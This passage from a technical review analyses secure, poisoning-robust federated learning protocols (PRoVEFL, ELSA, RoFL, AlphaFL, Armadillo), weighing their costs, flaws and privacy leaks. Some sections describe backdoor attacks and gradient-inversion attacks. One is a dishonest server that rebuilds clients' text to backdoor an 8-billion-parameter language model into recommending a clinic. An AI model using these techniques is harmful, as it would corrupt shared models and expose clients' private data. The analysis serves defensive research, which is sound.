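Servers can also verify each other's results, because clients publish a cryptographic commitment to every coordinate. For Krum, one server checks the other using pairings, operations that can confirm a product of hidden numbers. The procedure tests every coordinate for every pair of clients, so the work grows with the number of clients, although Kasyap and colleagues write that it doesn't. With 100 clients, 100,000 parameters and two servers, each server would check about 250 million values. Assuming one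 millisecond per pairing, this would take 69 hours of processor time, or more than half an hour when spread across the 112 logical processors of their test machine. Checking many values in one batch could reduce this time, but the reported times for Krum are too short to include the procedure as written.

The tests don't show whether these filters remove backdoors under encryption. Kasyap and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with up to 40% malicious clients, some of which planted a backdoor. Accuracy stayed near 90%, but they don't report the attack success rate.

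### Where more servers help

Extra servers help most with the encrypted arithmetic for Krum and the trimmed mean, since each server handles fewer coordinates. The gain is limited by how the encryption packs numbers together. With the settings Kasyap and colleagues used, one encrypted block has room for 16,384 numbers, and the servers process whole blocks even if they are partly empty. For 100,000 parameters, this gives:

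| Servers | Coordinates per server | Blocks per server for each client | Blocks encrypted by each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |

Going from two servers to ten can therefore speed up the work on blocks by a factor of four at most, and adding more servers wouldn't speed it up further. With ten servers, each client encrypts more blocks, so its computing time rises from 0.18 to 0.25 seconds. Larger models fill more blocks and can use more servers.

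Adding servers barely speeds up a filter that does little arithmetic. For a simple test of whether every coordinate stays within a limit, checking 200 clients took 2.90 seconds of server time with two servers and 2.68 seconds with four. With 500,000 parameters, the times were 3.52 and 3.41 seconds. One likely reason is that every server has to help decrypt every result, including results for coordinates that other servers handle, so adding servers doesn't reduce this work.

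Kasyap and colleagues report that adding servers doesn't change the traffic for Krum, the trimmed mean or FLTrust. They ran all the servers on one machine in their tests. On a real network, adding servers would also mean more machines waiting for the slowest one before each decryption.

### Shortening updates before the secure step

Arithmetic on hidden updates is so slow that reducing the number of coordinates matters far more here than for readable updates. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) applies this reduction to FLTrust with two servers. Each client adds a random mask r to its update g and sends g + r to the first server. The second server can generate r from a random seed it shares with the client, and it also holds the clean data and the trusted update.

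The servers can find the inner product with the trusted update without encryption. Each multiplies what it holds by the trusted update, and the second server subtracts its result from the first server's. The length of the update is harder to compute, because

‖g‖² = ‖g + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(g + r)·r

and the last term combines numbers from both servers. The second server therefore encrypts its mask. The first server multiplies each encrypted coordinate by the matching coordinate of g + r, adds up the products and returns the encrypted sum for decryption.

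One encrypted multiplication takes about 2.9 milliseconds, so a single update of 11.2 million parameters would take nine hours if the server did the multiplications one after another. Qin and colleagues cut this to about three seconds by first using a random projection to reduce each update to 1,120 numbers. They use these shorter versions only to measure the updates' lengths, and they average the full updates. They need fewer numbers than a pairwise filter does, because an error in one length affects only that update. About 330 numbers are enough for a 99% chance that an update's squared length changes by no more than 20%.

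Qin and colleagues measured a 25- to 35-fold reduction in computing time across three models, much smaller than the ten-thousandfold reduction in length. They describe the projection as negligible, but for the largest model it requires 1,120 × 11.2 million multiplications per update, which would take more than ten minutes at their own figure for one ordinary multiplication. A graphics processor would be much faster, but the table of random weights would still take up 50 gigabytes. The sparse sketch described earlier would avoid both problems.

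Traffic between the servers fell about 17-fold. With ten clients measured per round, compression could reduce it at most 21-fold, because the second server always sends one full-length vector, the weighted sum of the masks. With more clients, that vector would be a smaller share of the original traffic, so the reduction would be larger.

Two choices make these times shorter than they would be in practice. First, the encryption keys have only 512 bits, and researchers broke a key of that length as early as 1999. The usual minimum of 2,048 bits would make each encrypted operation roughly 16 to 64 times slower. Second, the online times exclude the work of encrypting the masks, which the second server does before training starts. As Qin and colleagues describe it, the server prepares a mask for every client in every round, but only a tenth of the clients take part each time, so about 90% of the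 masks are never used.

The compressed version kept its accuracy with up to 40% malicious clients. But none of the attacks planted a backdoor. They were meant to ruin the model, for example by reversing updates or mislabelling training images. Compression can at best preserve FLTrust's decisions, so it doesn't fix FLTrust's weakness against backdoors that respond to rare inputs.

Shortening the updates could save even more time in private FLAME. Computing a sparse sketch takes only additions and subtractions, so each server can sketch its own shares without contacting the other. With sketches of 6,000 numbers instead of 20 million parameters, the hidden distance calculations for 100 clients would take six seconds instead of more than five hours, according to the formula above. Clipping the full updates would still take a few minutes. The whole round might then take about ten minutes, with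 clustering as the slowest step.

With 1,000 clients, computing the distances would take ten minutes, but clustering with the distances hidden would take more than a day if its time kept rising sixfold with each doubling of the number of clients. If the servers could see the distances, clustering would take seconds. Revealing the distances saves little time when the updates are long, but with short sketches and many clients it would remove most of the remaining work.

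## Cheaper checks on the size of hidden updates

Many protocols for hidden updates check only the norm of each update, without comparing clients' updates to each other. The servers add up the squares of an update's d coordinates and test whether the total is below a limit. For n clients, this takes about nd multiplications per round, while comparing every pair of updates takes about n²d/2. With 10,000 clients, the norm check therefore needs about 5,000 times fewer multiplications on hidden numbers.

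Because the servers test each client's update separately, the client can also do part of the work. It knows its own update, so it can prove that it is short enough or supply random numbers that the servers would otherwise have to generate together. It can't do this for Krum, whose distances depend on other clients' updates. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits its method to tests that treat each client separately, which excludes Krum, the trimmed mean and the median.

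An L2 bound on hidden numbers needs a second limit, on the size of each coordinate, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wraps at 100, a coordinate of 10 squares to 100, which becomes 0. A client could send 10 in every coordinate and its update would appear to have length 0.

### What a norm bound stops

Suppose that n clients have equal weight, k of them are malicious, and no update may be longer than B. The malicious clients can then shift the shared model by at most kB/n per round, so moving it a distance D takes at least

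nD / (kB)

rounds. With 1,000 clients and no bound, one attacker can move the model by a distance of 1 in a single round by sending an update of length 1,000. Under a bound of 1.5, the same attacker needs at least 667 rounds, even if the honest clients do nothing to reverse the change. The server also has to limit each client's weight. Otherwise a client could stay within the bound and exaggerate its number of training examples.

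*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested norm bounds with 30 clients per round on handwritten digits and 40 on CIFAR-10. Without a bound, one malicious client planted a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 on the digits and by 100 on CIFAR-10. With L2 bounds of 4 and 5, the single-round attack failed, even when the client used one of three methods designed to work within a bound.

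The right bound on an update's length depends on the model and changes during training, because honest clients' updates get shorter as the model improves. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 30 was too loose to stop a persistent attacker, and a bound of 1 slowed training. Lycklama and colleagues therefore recommend 1.5 times the median length, which the server recalculates from lengths the clients report. The server doesn't need proof of these lengths, because a minority of dishonest clients can't push the median outside the range of the honest clients' values.

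### Backdoors that fit within the bound

A patient attacker can still plant a backdoor that responds to rare inputs. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, one malicious client took part in every round and kept its updates within the bound. Its backdoor that made the digit model read European-style sevens as ones reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds, and one that made the CIFAR-10 model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks reached 50% after 500 rounds. Backdoors for ordinary sevens and green cars succeeded less than 10% of the time, because honest clients had similar examples and their updates kept correcting the model.

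An attacker can turn a common input into a rare one by adding a small pattern of pixels. Adding the pattern raised the attack success rate by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and more than 25 on CIFAR-10. Researchers often test defences against such triggers, so a norm bound is weak against some of the most widely studied backdoors.

Lycklama and colleagues think that few attackers could keep this up in a large federation of phones. The attacker can use different phones in each round, but they must make up a large enough share of it. One client in 40, as in the CIFAR-10 test, would be about 160 of the 6,500 phones in a round for Google's keyboard. If the server picks phones at random, the attacker has to control about 2.5% of the 35.5 million available phones, or almost 900,000. A smaller share might also work, but more slowly.

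A norm bound protects hospitals much less than it protects phones, because one malicious hospital in a federation of four takes part in every round and contributes a quarter of the average. When attackers controlled 27% of the clients in each round of the digit test, even the backdoor for ordinary sevens succeeded more than half the time.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also consider norm checks too simple. In *ByzSFL*, they propose a stronger test that still checks each client separately. Each client computes its own FLTrust weight and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the weight is correct. The paper reports that this is about 100 times faster than existing methods, but the speedup doesn't fix FLTrust's weakness against backdoors built on rare inputs.

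### Two servers and a helpful client

Prio, a 2017 system for collecting private statistics, has each client split its data, and a proof that the data is valid, into shares for several servers. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains that the servers learn nothing about the data except whether it is valid, as long as at least one of them is honest, but that all of them must be honest for the proof to be reliable. If the check contains M multiplications and the arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, a false proof passes with probability at most (2M − 2)/p. For 16 million multiplications and a p of about 2⁶⁴, that limit is roughly two in a trillion.

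The servers in Prio exchange almost no data, but clients and servers both have to do a lot of computation. ELSA replaces the proof with a calculation that two servers carry out together:

1. The client writes each coordinate in binary and splits every bit between the servers. They accept only a fixed number of bits per coordinate, which limits its size without any calculation. Three bits, for example, allow values up to 7.
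2. The servers turn the bits into shares of ordinary numbers. If they hold the bits p and q, the hidden bit is p + q − 2pq, so they need one joint multiplication per bit.
3. They square each coordinate, add up the squares and compare the total with the bound. They learn only whether the update passes.

The multiplications use up random helper numbers, like the Beaver triples in the private version of FLAME. Two servers need a lot of traffic to generate such numbers together, so in ELSA the client supplies them. To square a coordinate x, the servers need shares of a random number a and of its square. If x is 3 and a is 7, they reveal x − a = −4 and compute

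x² = a² + 2a(x − a) + (x − a)² = 49 − 56 + 16 = 9

A malicious client could supply a false square to make a large update look small. ELSA therefore requires two pairs of numbers for each coordinate. The servers use one pair in a random test of the other, then discard it.

Knowing these numbers also helps the client guard against a malicious server. The client can work out every message the servers should exchange about its update, and it sends both servers a short digital fingerprint of those messages. If one server deviates, the other detects this and stops processing the update before anything leaks. Rathee and colleagues found that this protection adds 7% to 25% to the running time and almost no traffic.

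Against a malicious server, it protects only the clients' privacy. That server can still falsify the sum or let an oversized update through, so it could plant a backdoor. It can also make an honest client look malicious, because the honest server can't tell whether the client or the malicious server caused a mismatch.

ELSA's helper numbers take up far more space than the update. For a model with 500,000 parameters, each client sends 258 megabytes, compared with 2 megabytes for an ordinary update at four bytes per number. Clients with slow connections can leave most of the helper numbers to the servers, which reduces their upload 16-fold. If 10% of clients do this, the total running time rises by 5% and the traffic between servers by 15%. If they leave all the helper numbers to the servers, their upload falls 137-fold, but the running time and the traffic between servers both roughly double.

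In *SeaFlame* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), clients send shares of whole numbers instead of separate bits, and the servers check random combinations of values. Compared with ELSA, this cuts traffic by a factor of up to 10.5 for a client and 6 for a server. However, SeaFlame needs "1.25-1.86 times additional end-to-end runtime", which probably means it takes 25% to 86% longer.

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) also protects the result against a malicious server. It gives each hidden value x a tag equal to αx, where α is a random key that the two servers hold in shares. A server that secretly adds 1 to x would also have to add α to the tag, and it doesn't know α. The servers verify the tags before they accept the sum, so the honest server detects the change and stops. A malicious server can therefore still halt training.

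AlphaFL takes 25% to 79% longer than ELSA but uses less traffic. These figures assume that a malicious server doesn't collude with malicious clients. Protecting against such collusion requires a more complicated protocol. AlphaFL can also calculate a new bound on update size in each round from the clients' hidden updates. The servers then add up the accepted updates without learning the bound or which clients passed, so an attacker on one server can't work out from the results how large an update may be.

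Preventing a malicious server from halting training requires at least three servers. *Mario* (Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu) presents a system that finishes with the correct sum if fewer than half of the servers are malicious. Clients encrypt their updates and prove that the values are within range. The paper reports that Mario is 3.4 times as fast as ELSA, despite providing a stronger guarantee.

### One server and a proof from every client

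Lycklama and colleagues heard from companies that had struggled to set up non-colluding servers, even with an outside non-profit organisation, so RoFL needs only one server. Each client sends a cryptographic commitment for every coordinate of its update, which hides the number and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can add up the commitments and open only the total. The client also attaches zero-knowledge range proofs, which show that the hidden numbers lie between set limits. For an L2 bound, the client also commits to the square of every coordinate.

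For a model with 262,000 parameters, a powerful client took about 155 seconds to create the proofs, and a weaker machine took about eight minutes. If a phone drawing four watts also took eight minutes, it would use about 2,000 joules, almost three times the 720 joules assumed earlier for training. The server took 19 to 20 seconds to verify each client's proofs. Each client sent 51 megabytes for an L-infinity bound, 48 times as much as without protection, or 75 megabytes for an L2 bound, 72 times as much.

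For an L-infinity bound, the server can save time by checking a random sample of coordinates. It picks the sample after the clients have committed to their updates, so they can't adjust the values it will check. If at least 0.5% of the coordinates are too large, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling reduced the powerful client's time from 154 to 9 seconds and the server's from 19 to 3 seconds per client. But if only 26 of the 262,000 coordinates were too large, the sample would miss them all about 69% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think that a backdoor confined to so few coordinates would have to be extremely sophisticated. Sampling doesn't work for an L2 bound, because a single huge coordinate can make the sum of squares wrap around.

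Shortening the updates is another way to make L2 bounds faster to check. Clients train only 40,000 numbers, which a fixed matrix expands into changes to all 273,000 parameters of a CIFAR-10 model. With 48 clients, this cut a full training round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. Plain secure aggregation took 21 seconds and reached 86%.

The server can also start the next round while it verifies the proofs from the last one. If it finds a false proof, it restores the previous model. This saved 39% of the time on CIFAR-10. In a text-generation test, verification added no delay, because the clients took longer to train and create new proofs than the server took to verify the old ones.

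EIFFeL needs no range proofs because the clients verify one another. Each client splits its update and a Prio-style proof among all the other clients, which check the proof and add up their shares of the valid updates. Some of these verifiers may lie, so the shares contain enough redundancy for the server to correct wrong answers. The method can enforce any test that checks a single update, uses only additions and multiplications, and has public settings. A round with 100 clients and a small digit classifier took 2.4 seconds.

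EIFFeL's cost nevertheless grows much faster than n. Every client has to send a full-length share to every other client. For 100 clients and an 11-million-parameter model, that is at least 4.4 gigabytes per client at four bytes per number. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, compare how the single-server systems scale. In their comparison, C is the size of a small committee of clients that helps decrypt the sum, and an exchange is one message from the server and the clients' replies:

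| System | Client's computation | Server's computation | Exchanges per round | Finishes if clients disrupt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | dn² | dn³ | 4 | Yes |
| RoFL | d log n | dn | 6 | No |
| ACORN-detect | d log n | dn | 7 | No |
| ACORN-robust | d log n + log² n | dn + n log² n | 6 + log n | Yes |
| Armadillo | d + C (committee: n + C) | dn + Cn | 3 | Yes |

The entries show only how the work grows, so two systems with the same entry can differ greatly in speed. The last column matters because a malicious client can sabotage the masks that hide the updates, even if its own update is short. RoFL's server detects this but can't identify the client responsible, so it abandons the round and starts again with other clients.

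ACORN (Bell et al., 2023) uses much smaller proofs than RoFL and has two versions. ACORN-detect, like RoFL, stops when it detects a disruption. ACORN-robust identifies the disruptive clients step by step and removes their updates, which takes many more messages. With 1,000 clients, ACORN-robust finishes within 9 to 13 exchanges in at least 90% of cases, depending on the share of malicious clients.

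Armadillo avoids the step-by-step search. Each client encrypts its update under its own short key, proves that it did so correctly, and sends shares of the key to the committee. The committee members add up the shares from all accepted clients. The server can then reconstruct the sum of the keys and decrypt the sum of the updates, but not any single update. The committee's work doesn't depend on the size of the model. With 2,000 clients, each member takes 0.15 seconds to check and decrypt the shares.

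Fewer exchanges also mean less waiting. If a protocol fails once 10% of the clients have dropped out, the server can lose 3.3% in each of three exchanges but only 1.1% in each of nine, so with nine it has to wait longer for slow phones in each exchange. In simulations with 1,000 clients, the server waited 12 seconds per exchange with Armadillo and 22.5 to 25.5 seconds with ACORN-robust. The whole process took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Ma and colleagues estimated ACORN-robust's computing time because its designers hadn't implemented it, but waiting makes up most of the total.

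These tests used updates of about 1,000 to 16,000 numbers. For an update of 16,000 numbers, a client takes 15 seconds to prepare a 660-kilobyte message, and the server spends 15 milliseconds on each additional client. If computation keeps growing in proportion to the length of the update, a client with an 11-million-parameter model would need almost three hours and send about 350 megabytes. Ma and colleagues intend Armadillo only for small models.

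### Where each system puts the work

Kasyap and colleagues compare Prio and ELSA with their own system, PRoVEFL, which uses homomorphic encryption. The following figures are for 200 clients, 500,000 parameters and an L-infinity bound:

| | Client time (s) | Sent per client (MB) | Server time (s) | Sent per server (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 78.3 | 262 | 457.9 | 0.01 |
| ELSA | 38.0 | 258 | 31.4 | 12,800 |
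| PRoVEFL, two servers | 0.73 | 20 | 3.52 | 10 |
| PRoVEFL, four servers | 0.74 | 20 | 3.41 | 10 |

Kasyap and colleagues ran PRoVEFL themselves, but their figures for Prio and ELSA exactly match those that Rathee and colleagues published in 2023. Rathee and colleagues used two servers in different US states, each with 32 virtual processors. PRoVEFL ran on one machine with 112 logical processors, so its messages didn't cross a real network. The ninefold difference in server time between ELSA and PRoVEFL therefore comes partly from the test conditions. Prio's client time is too low because the client ran out of memory.

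PRoVEFL's traffic also looks too low. The traffic per server is the same for 50 clients as for 200, although the servers have to test every client's update. When the same system runs FLTrust, which also treats each client separately, the traffic doubles when the number of clients doubles. The 10 megabytes may cover only part of the process, such as decrypting the final sum.

ELSA is almost 15 times as fast as Prio on the servers because it replaces computation with network traffic, which doesn't necessarily save energy. At the 720 watts per server and 0.01 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte assumed earlier, Prio's servers and network would use about 0.7 kilowatt-hours per round and ELSA's about 0.8. SeaFlame would use less energy. Its network would need only about 0.1 kilowatt-hours if it achieved its largest reported reduction in total traffic, a factor of about eight.

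A comparison with RoFL covers three other models, 48 clients and an L2 bound. The times are in seconds:

| Parameters | RoFL | ELSA | PRoVEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 278 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 273,000 | 2,229 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| 818,000 | 4,742 | 18.1 | 1.1 |

Rathee and colleagues couldn't get RoFL's code to run, so they took its times from the RoFL paper. Their figures equal the published round times minus the round times for plain secure aggregation, and the two larger figures are extrapolations. All the figures are for the version of RoFL that doesn't shorten updates. With shortened updates, RoFL's extra time for the middle model would be 187 seconds, about 26 times ELSA's instead of 305 times, although ELSA could shorten its updates too.

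For the largest model, RoFL and ELSA send almost the same amount of data in total (11.4 and 12.0 gigabytes). RoFL's clients send all of it, while ELSA's servers send almost half. Kasyap and colleagues give ELSA's traffic as 18.1 gigabytes, apparently because they copied the running time into the wrong column. They give PRoVEFL's traffic as 0.016 gigabytes, which can't be the total, because 48 unencrypted updates of 818,000 numbers would take up 0.039 gigabytes even at one byte per number. At the 20 megabytes per client in their other test, 48 clients would send almost one gigabyte.

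The work grows only in proportion to n, but it is still large for a federation of phones. Each of ELSA's servers sends 128 bytes for every coordinate of every update. With 6,500 phones and ten million parameters, that is 8.3 terabytes per round, which takes almost two hours at ten gigabits per second. Each phone would upload about 5 gigabytes, or 320 megabytes if it left most of the helper numbers to the servers. With RoFL, verifying every coordinate on a single machine like the one in its tests would take almost eight weeks. By comparison, Google's keyboard models completed a round every 14 to 18 minutes.

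## What the servers can learn about clients

A server that checks updates for backdoors also learns about the clients that sent them. If it can read the updates, it can sometimes reconstruct the clients' training data. Filtering updates that the server cannot read reveals less, but it still produces distances, orderings or lists of rejected clients. Some published protocols reveal far more than their designers intended.

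### Training data in readable updates

The leak is easiest to follow in a single artificial neuron that trains on one example. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. Training changes each weight and the bias according to its gradient. *SSGD* (2020) explains that a weight's gradient equals the bias's gradient times the input. If two weights have gradients of 6 and 15 and the bias has a gradient of 3, the inputs were 2 and 5. A real update mixes many examples and several training steps, so an attacker has to separate their effects.

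*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) recovered images pixel by pixel and text word by word. Its attack starts from random inputs and adjusts them until they produce the observed gradients. DAGER, a 2024 attack on language models, instead tests which words fit the gradients. According to *SOMP* (2026), DAGER can reconstruct entire batches of text exactly, although *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes its search as very inefficient. DAGER also works poorly when the gradients contain small errors. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced DAGER's yes-or-no test with a gradual search. This attack still reached a word-overlap score above 70% with noise that reduced DAGER's results to almost nothing.

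A dishonest server can use reconstructed text to plant a backdoor of its own. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, four clients trained a language model with eight billion parameters to answer medical questions. The server recovered words from their updates, had another language model write plausible questions and answers around them, and used the result to make the combined model recommend a particular clinic. The paper reports that 5% to 20% of the clients' gradients are enough, and its main tests used 20%. Text from other sources worked less well:

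| Text the server trained on | Attack success rate (%) | Quality of ordinary answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no backdoor) | – | 7.7 |
| Text that a language model made up | 93 | 4.7 |
| Public medical questions | 32 | 5.8 |
| Text rebuilt from clients' updates | 95 | 7.4 |

The attack worked about as well when the clients trained only LoRA adapters, though the adapters were unusually large. Filtering client updates can't prevent the attack, because the server adds the backdoor after combining the updates.

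### What one slice contains

When servers divide the coordinates, each reads only part of every update, but a small part can be enough to learn about a client. In a fully connected network that classifies 784-pixel digits, the calculation for a single neuron needs only 784 weights and one bias.

In a language model, the embedding table has one row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). If the model uses separate tables for input and output, a training step changes only the input rows for tokens that occur in the text. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, used these changes to identify 866 of the 921 different tokens in four clients' combined text, with no false positives. When the input and output shared one table, they found 875 of 906, but only about a fifth of the tokens they listed were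 in the text.

Scattering the coordinates at random among the servers makes this worse, because every server would learn which words a client used. Each embedding row in the first model has 768 numbers, so each of 16 servers would receive about 48 of them and could tell whether the row had changed. If each server took a continuous block instead, only the servers with parts of the embedding table would learn the words directly. But other layers also reveal words. *When the Aggregator Cheats* recovers them from a single matrix in the first layer, which holds about 0.2% of the parameters in the Llama model it tested.

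### Learning from sums

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but everyone who receives the new model can work out their average. A client can then subtract its own contribution. Shrikanth and colleagues used the remainder to recover other clients' sentences. Their attack proposes likely sentences, checks which ones fit, subtracts their gradients and searches again. With four other clients and 32 short sentences from each, it recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly on the first pass and 100 by the end.

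The abstract reports 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack outputs is real, but precision fell to 80% and then 67% on longer texts. The attack works fully only on language models with a particular internal layout. Recovery also approaches zero as the combined text grows. If 6,500 phones each trained on just 100 tokens, they would use 650,000 in total, ten times the largest amount tested. A few hospitals training on short notes are much closer to the conditions in which the attack succeeded.

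Leakage can also build up over several rounds, as *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes. The attack in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) relies on different clients taking part in each round. The server knows who took part, so every sum gives it another equation about the clients. It solves these equations for a few features of each update, which is more accurate than estimating whole updates first. Kerkouche and colleagues used the attack to infer which clients had trained on a particular example and which were trying to ruin the model. Clients can't detect the attack because the server follows the protocol. But the attack needs clients that take part often. For Google's Japanese keyboard model, 3,000 rounds would provide only 3,000 equations for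 8.5 million phones.

A backdoor filter can make this attack possible in a small federation. If the same four hospitals contribute to every sum, the server cannot separate their updates. But if the filter rejects one hospital in some rounds, the server can approximate that hospital's update by subtracting sums, as it can with the overlapping groups in repeated group testing.

### Distances and lists of rejected clients

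The two-server version of Krum described earlier lets one server see the distance between each pair of updates. These distances show which clients have similar data. They reveal more if the server colludes with clients that choose their updates carefully. Suppose an honest client's update is (3, 1, 2), and two colluding clients send (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The squared distances to the honest update are 14 and 9. The difference, 5, is one less than twice the honest update's first coordinate, so that coordinate is 3.

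Each additional colluding client reveals one more number about every honest update, far too little to recover the update's 11 million parameters. But the colluders can choose what to measure, and could send the update that a particular patient's record would produce. The distances would then show how strongly each hospital's update points in the same direction. A strong match may mean that the hospital trained on that record.

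Clusters reveal the same similarities in less detail. A list of rejected clients reveals only whether each client was rejected in each round, but filters tend to reject updates trained on unusual data, so repeated rejections can single out a hospital with unusual patients. AlphaFL avoids this by hiding from the servers which clients passed its norm check.

### PRoVEFL's trimmed mean

In the trimmed mean that Kasyap and colleagues describe, the servers sort the clients' values by decrypting the differences between them, all multiplied by the same secret number r. If three clients hold 3, 5 and 9 and r is 7, the servers decrypt 7 × (5 − 3) = 14 and 7 × (9 − 5) = 28. From these results they learn the order, but also that the second gap is twice the first, because r cancels when they divide one result by the other. Since r is the same for every coordinate and client, the servers learn all the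 differences between updates except for their common scale.

The paper's privacy proof doesn't cover this because it treats each coordinate separately. It also assumes the products wrap around at a large prime, which would make each one look random. But wrapping would also scramble their order, which the servers need for sorting.

Kasyap and colleagues recognise that a client and a server could find r together. In the example, two clients that reveal their values of 3 and 5 let the server find r by dividing 14 by 2. One client is enough if the server can guess another client's value, such as a zero for a word that the other client never used. With r and one complete update, the server can calculate all the other updates.

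As a countermeasure, they add a random number to each masked difference. To leave the order unchanged, this number must be less than half of r times the smallest gap between two values. This prevents the colluders from finding r exactly, but the added numbers are so small that the colluders can still closely estimate r and the differences between honest clients' values. Suppose that r is 10,000 and the smallest gap is 0.01, so the added numbers are below 50. Two colluding clients know that their values differ by 2, and the server decrypts 20,037. It divides this by 2 and estimates r as 10,018.5. If the server then decrypts 7,512 for two honest clients, it estimates their difference as 0.7498, and the true value is 0.75.

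Using a separate random multiplier for every comparison would prevent the servers from using one known difference to calculate the others. For 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, this would require about 100 million multipliers per round. The servers would still learn more than five bits of information about each client's value for every coordinate from the order alone.

PRoVEFL's version of FLTrust leaks more directly. The servers decrypt each coordinate of a client's update multiplied by r and by the matching coordinate of their own trusted update. They know the trusted update, so they can divide by it wherever it isn't zero and obtain the client's update multiplied by r. The calculation for a single neuron still works because r cancels in the division, as when 6r divided by 3r gives 2. With Krum, the selected client's update becomes the update to the shared model, so every client receives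 it whatever encryption the servers use.

### Commitments that anyone can open

PRoVEFL's servers verify each other using public commitments of the form gᵘ, where u is a coordinate, g is public and the arithmetic is modular. With g = 3 and arithmetic modulo 17, the commitments to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 3, 9, 10 and 13. Anyone who sees the commitment 10 and knows that u is between 0 and 4 can tell that u is 3.

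Real systems use far larger numbers, and Kasyap and colleagues rely on the difficulty of recovering u from gᵘ. This is infeasible if u could be any of about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, but model parameters have few plausible values. A coordinate between −1 and 1 with four decimal places has only 20,001 possible values. An observer can calculate the commitment to each value once and then look up every coordinate of every client's update. As the paper describes them, the commitments therefore expose the updates to anyone, without collusion or breaking the encryption.

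The usual remedy is to mix a fresh random number into each commitment, but the equations for verifying results would then have to account for it. Those equations already omit the random numbers that Kasyap and colleagues add to the masked differences, so as written, even an honest server's results would fail verification.

### A flaw in ShieldFL and its repair

ShieldFL, an earlier defence with two servers, has a related weakness. It measures the cosine between each client's update and the previous round's combined update. The first server adds the same random number to the matching coordinates of both, and the second server decrypts the results. If the coordinates are 5 and 2 and the random number is 40, the second server sees 45 and 42 and can subtract them to get the original difference of 3. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo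 and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works for every coordinate and every client. All the clients know the previous combined update, so any one of them could give it to the second server, which could then work out everyone else's update.

The calculation also works if the two coordinates get different random numbers, although Wu and colleagues write that the numbers must be the same. For coordinates 5 and 2 and random numbers 40 and 70, the second server multiplies 45 by 72 and gets 3,240. The first server chose 40 and 70, so it can subtract 5 × 70, 2 × 40 and 40 × 70 without decrypting the 5 or the 2. This leaves 10, the correct product.

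The repair uses encryption that lets the first server multiply the clients' updates without decrypting them. The first server adds noise to the encrypted products, so the second server sees only noisy values when it decrypts and sums them. The first server then subtracts the noise from the total. The servers exchange messages twice instead of four times. The first server still sees each client's cosines.

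This scheme's key distribution creates another weakness. A key centre splits the same secret key between the two servers and also between the first server and each client. If the key is 50, the servers might hold 20 and 30, while the first server and one client hold 12 and 38. If that client gives its 38 to the first server, the server has the whole key and can decrypt every update. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that honest clients' updates remain private even if one server and some clients are malicious.

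Researchers had already found leaks in two other two-server defences, PEFL and LSFL. Wu and colleagues attribute such leaks to the steps that measure similarity, in which the servers repeatedly compare updates with the same baseline.

### How many servers have to be honest

ELSA and the private version of FLAME keep updates hidden as long as their two servers don't collude. PRoVEFL's designers aim for privacy even if all but one of the servers are dishonest, which for two servers is the same condition. Other protocols need an honest majority. Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each server, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker can read at least some updates is then:

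| Servers | One server is enough | Attacker needs a majority | Attacker needs every server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% | 0.00003% |

Adding servers therefore strengthens privacy if they must all cooperate to decrypt an update, but weakens it if each holds readable data. If the servers divide the clients among themselves, each break-in exposes fewer clients, so the expected share of exposed clients stays at 5%. If every server receives every update, as in Garfield, one break-in exposes every client.

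If a protocol requires all five servers and each is unavailable 1% of the time, about 5% of rounds can't finish. A majority protocol can continue without one or two of them, but Wu and colleagues consider it hard to ensure that most servers are honest.

Servers can also collude with clients. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with three or more servers, each of which may collude with almost any group of clients. The paper excludes groups that contain all the clients but one, because the sum would then reveal the last client's update. Three of four hospitals could work out the fourth's update this way under any protocol that publishes the sum. In a system open to the public, a dishonest server can enrol its own phones, so a protocol that fails when one server and one client collude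 provides little protection.

The table's figures also assume that break-ins are independent. If one company runs all the servers, a single administrator, court order or software flaw could expose every share, so those servers shouldn't count as non-colluding. Two companies that rent machines from the same cloud provider are more independent, but the provider physically controls both machines. *When the Aggregator Cheats* notes that large providers such as AWS and Aliyun often host the server in federated training of language models. If there is a 1% chance that someone gains access to all of a provider's machines, the risk of exposure is at least 1% however many servers the federation rents there. Separate operators on separate clouds would avoid this, but the companies that RoFL's designers spoke to had struggled to set up even two independent servers.

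### What differential privacy adds and costs

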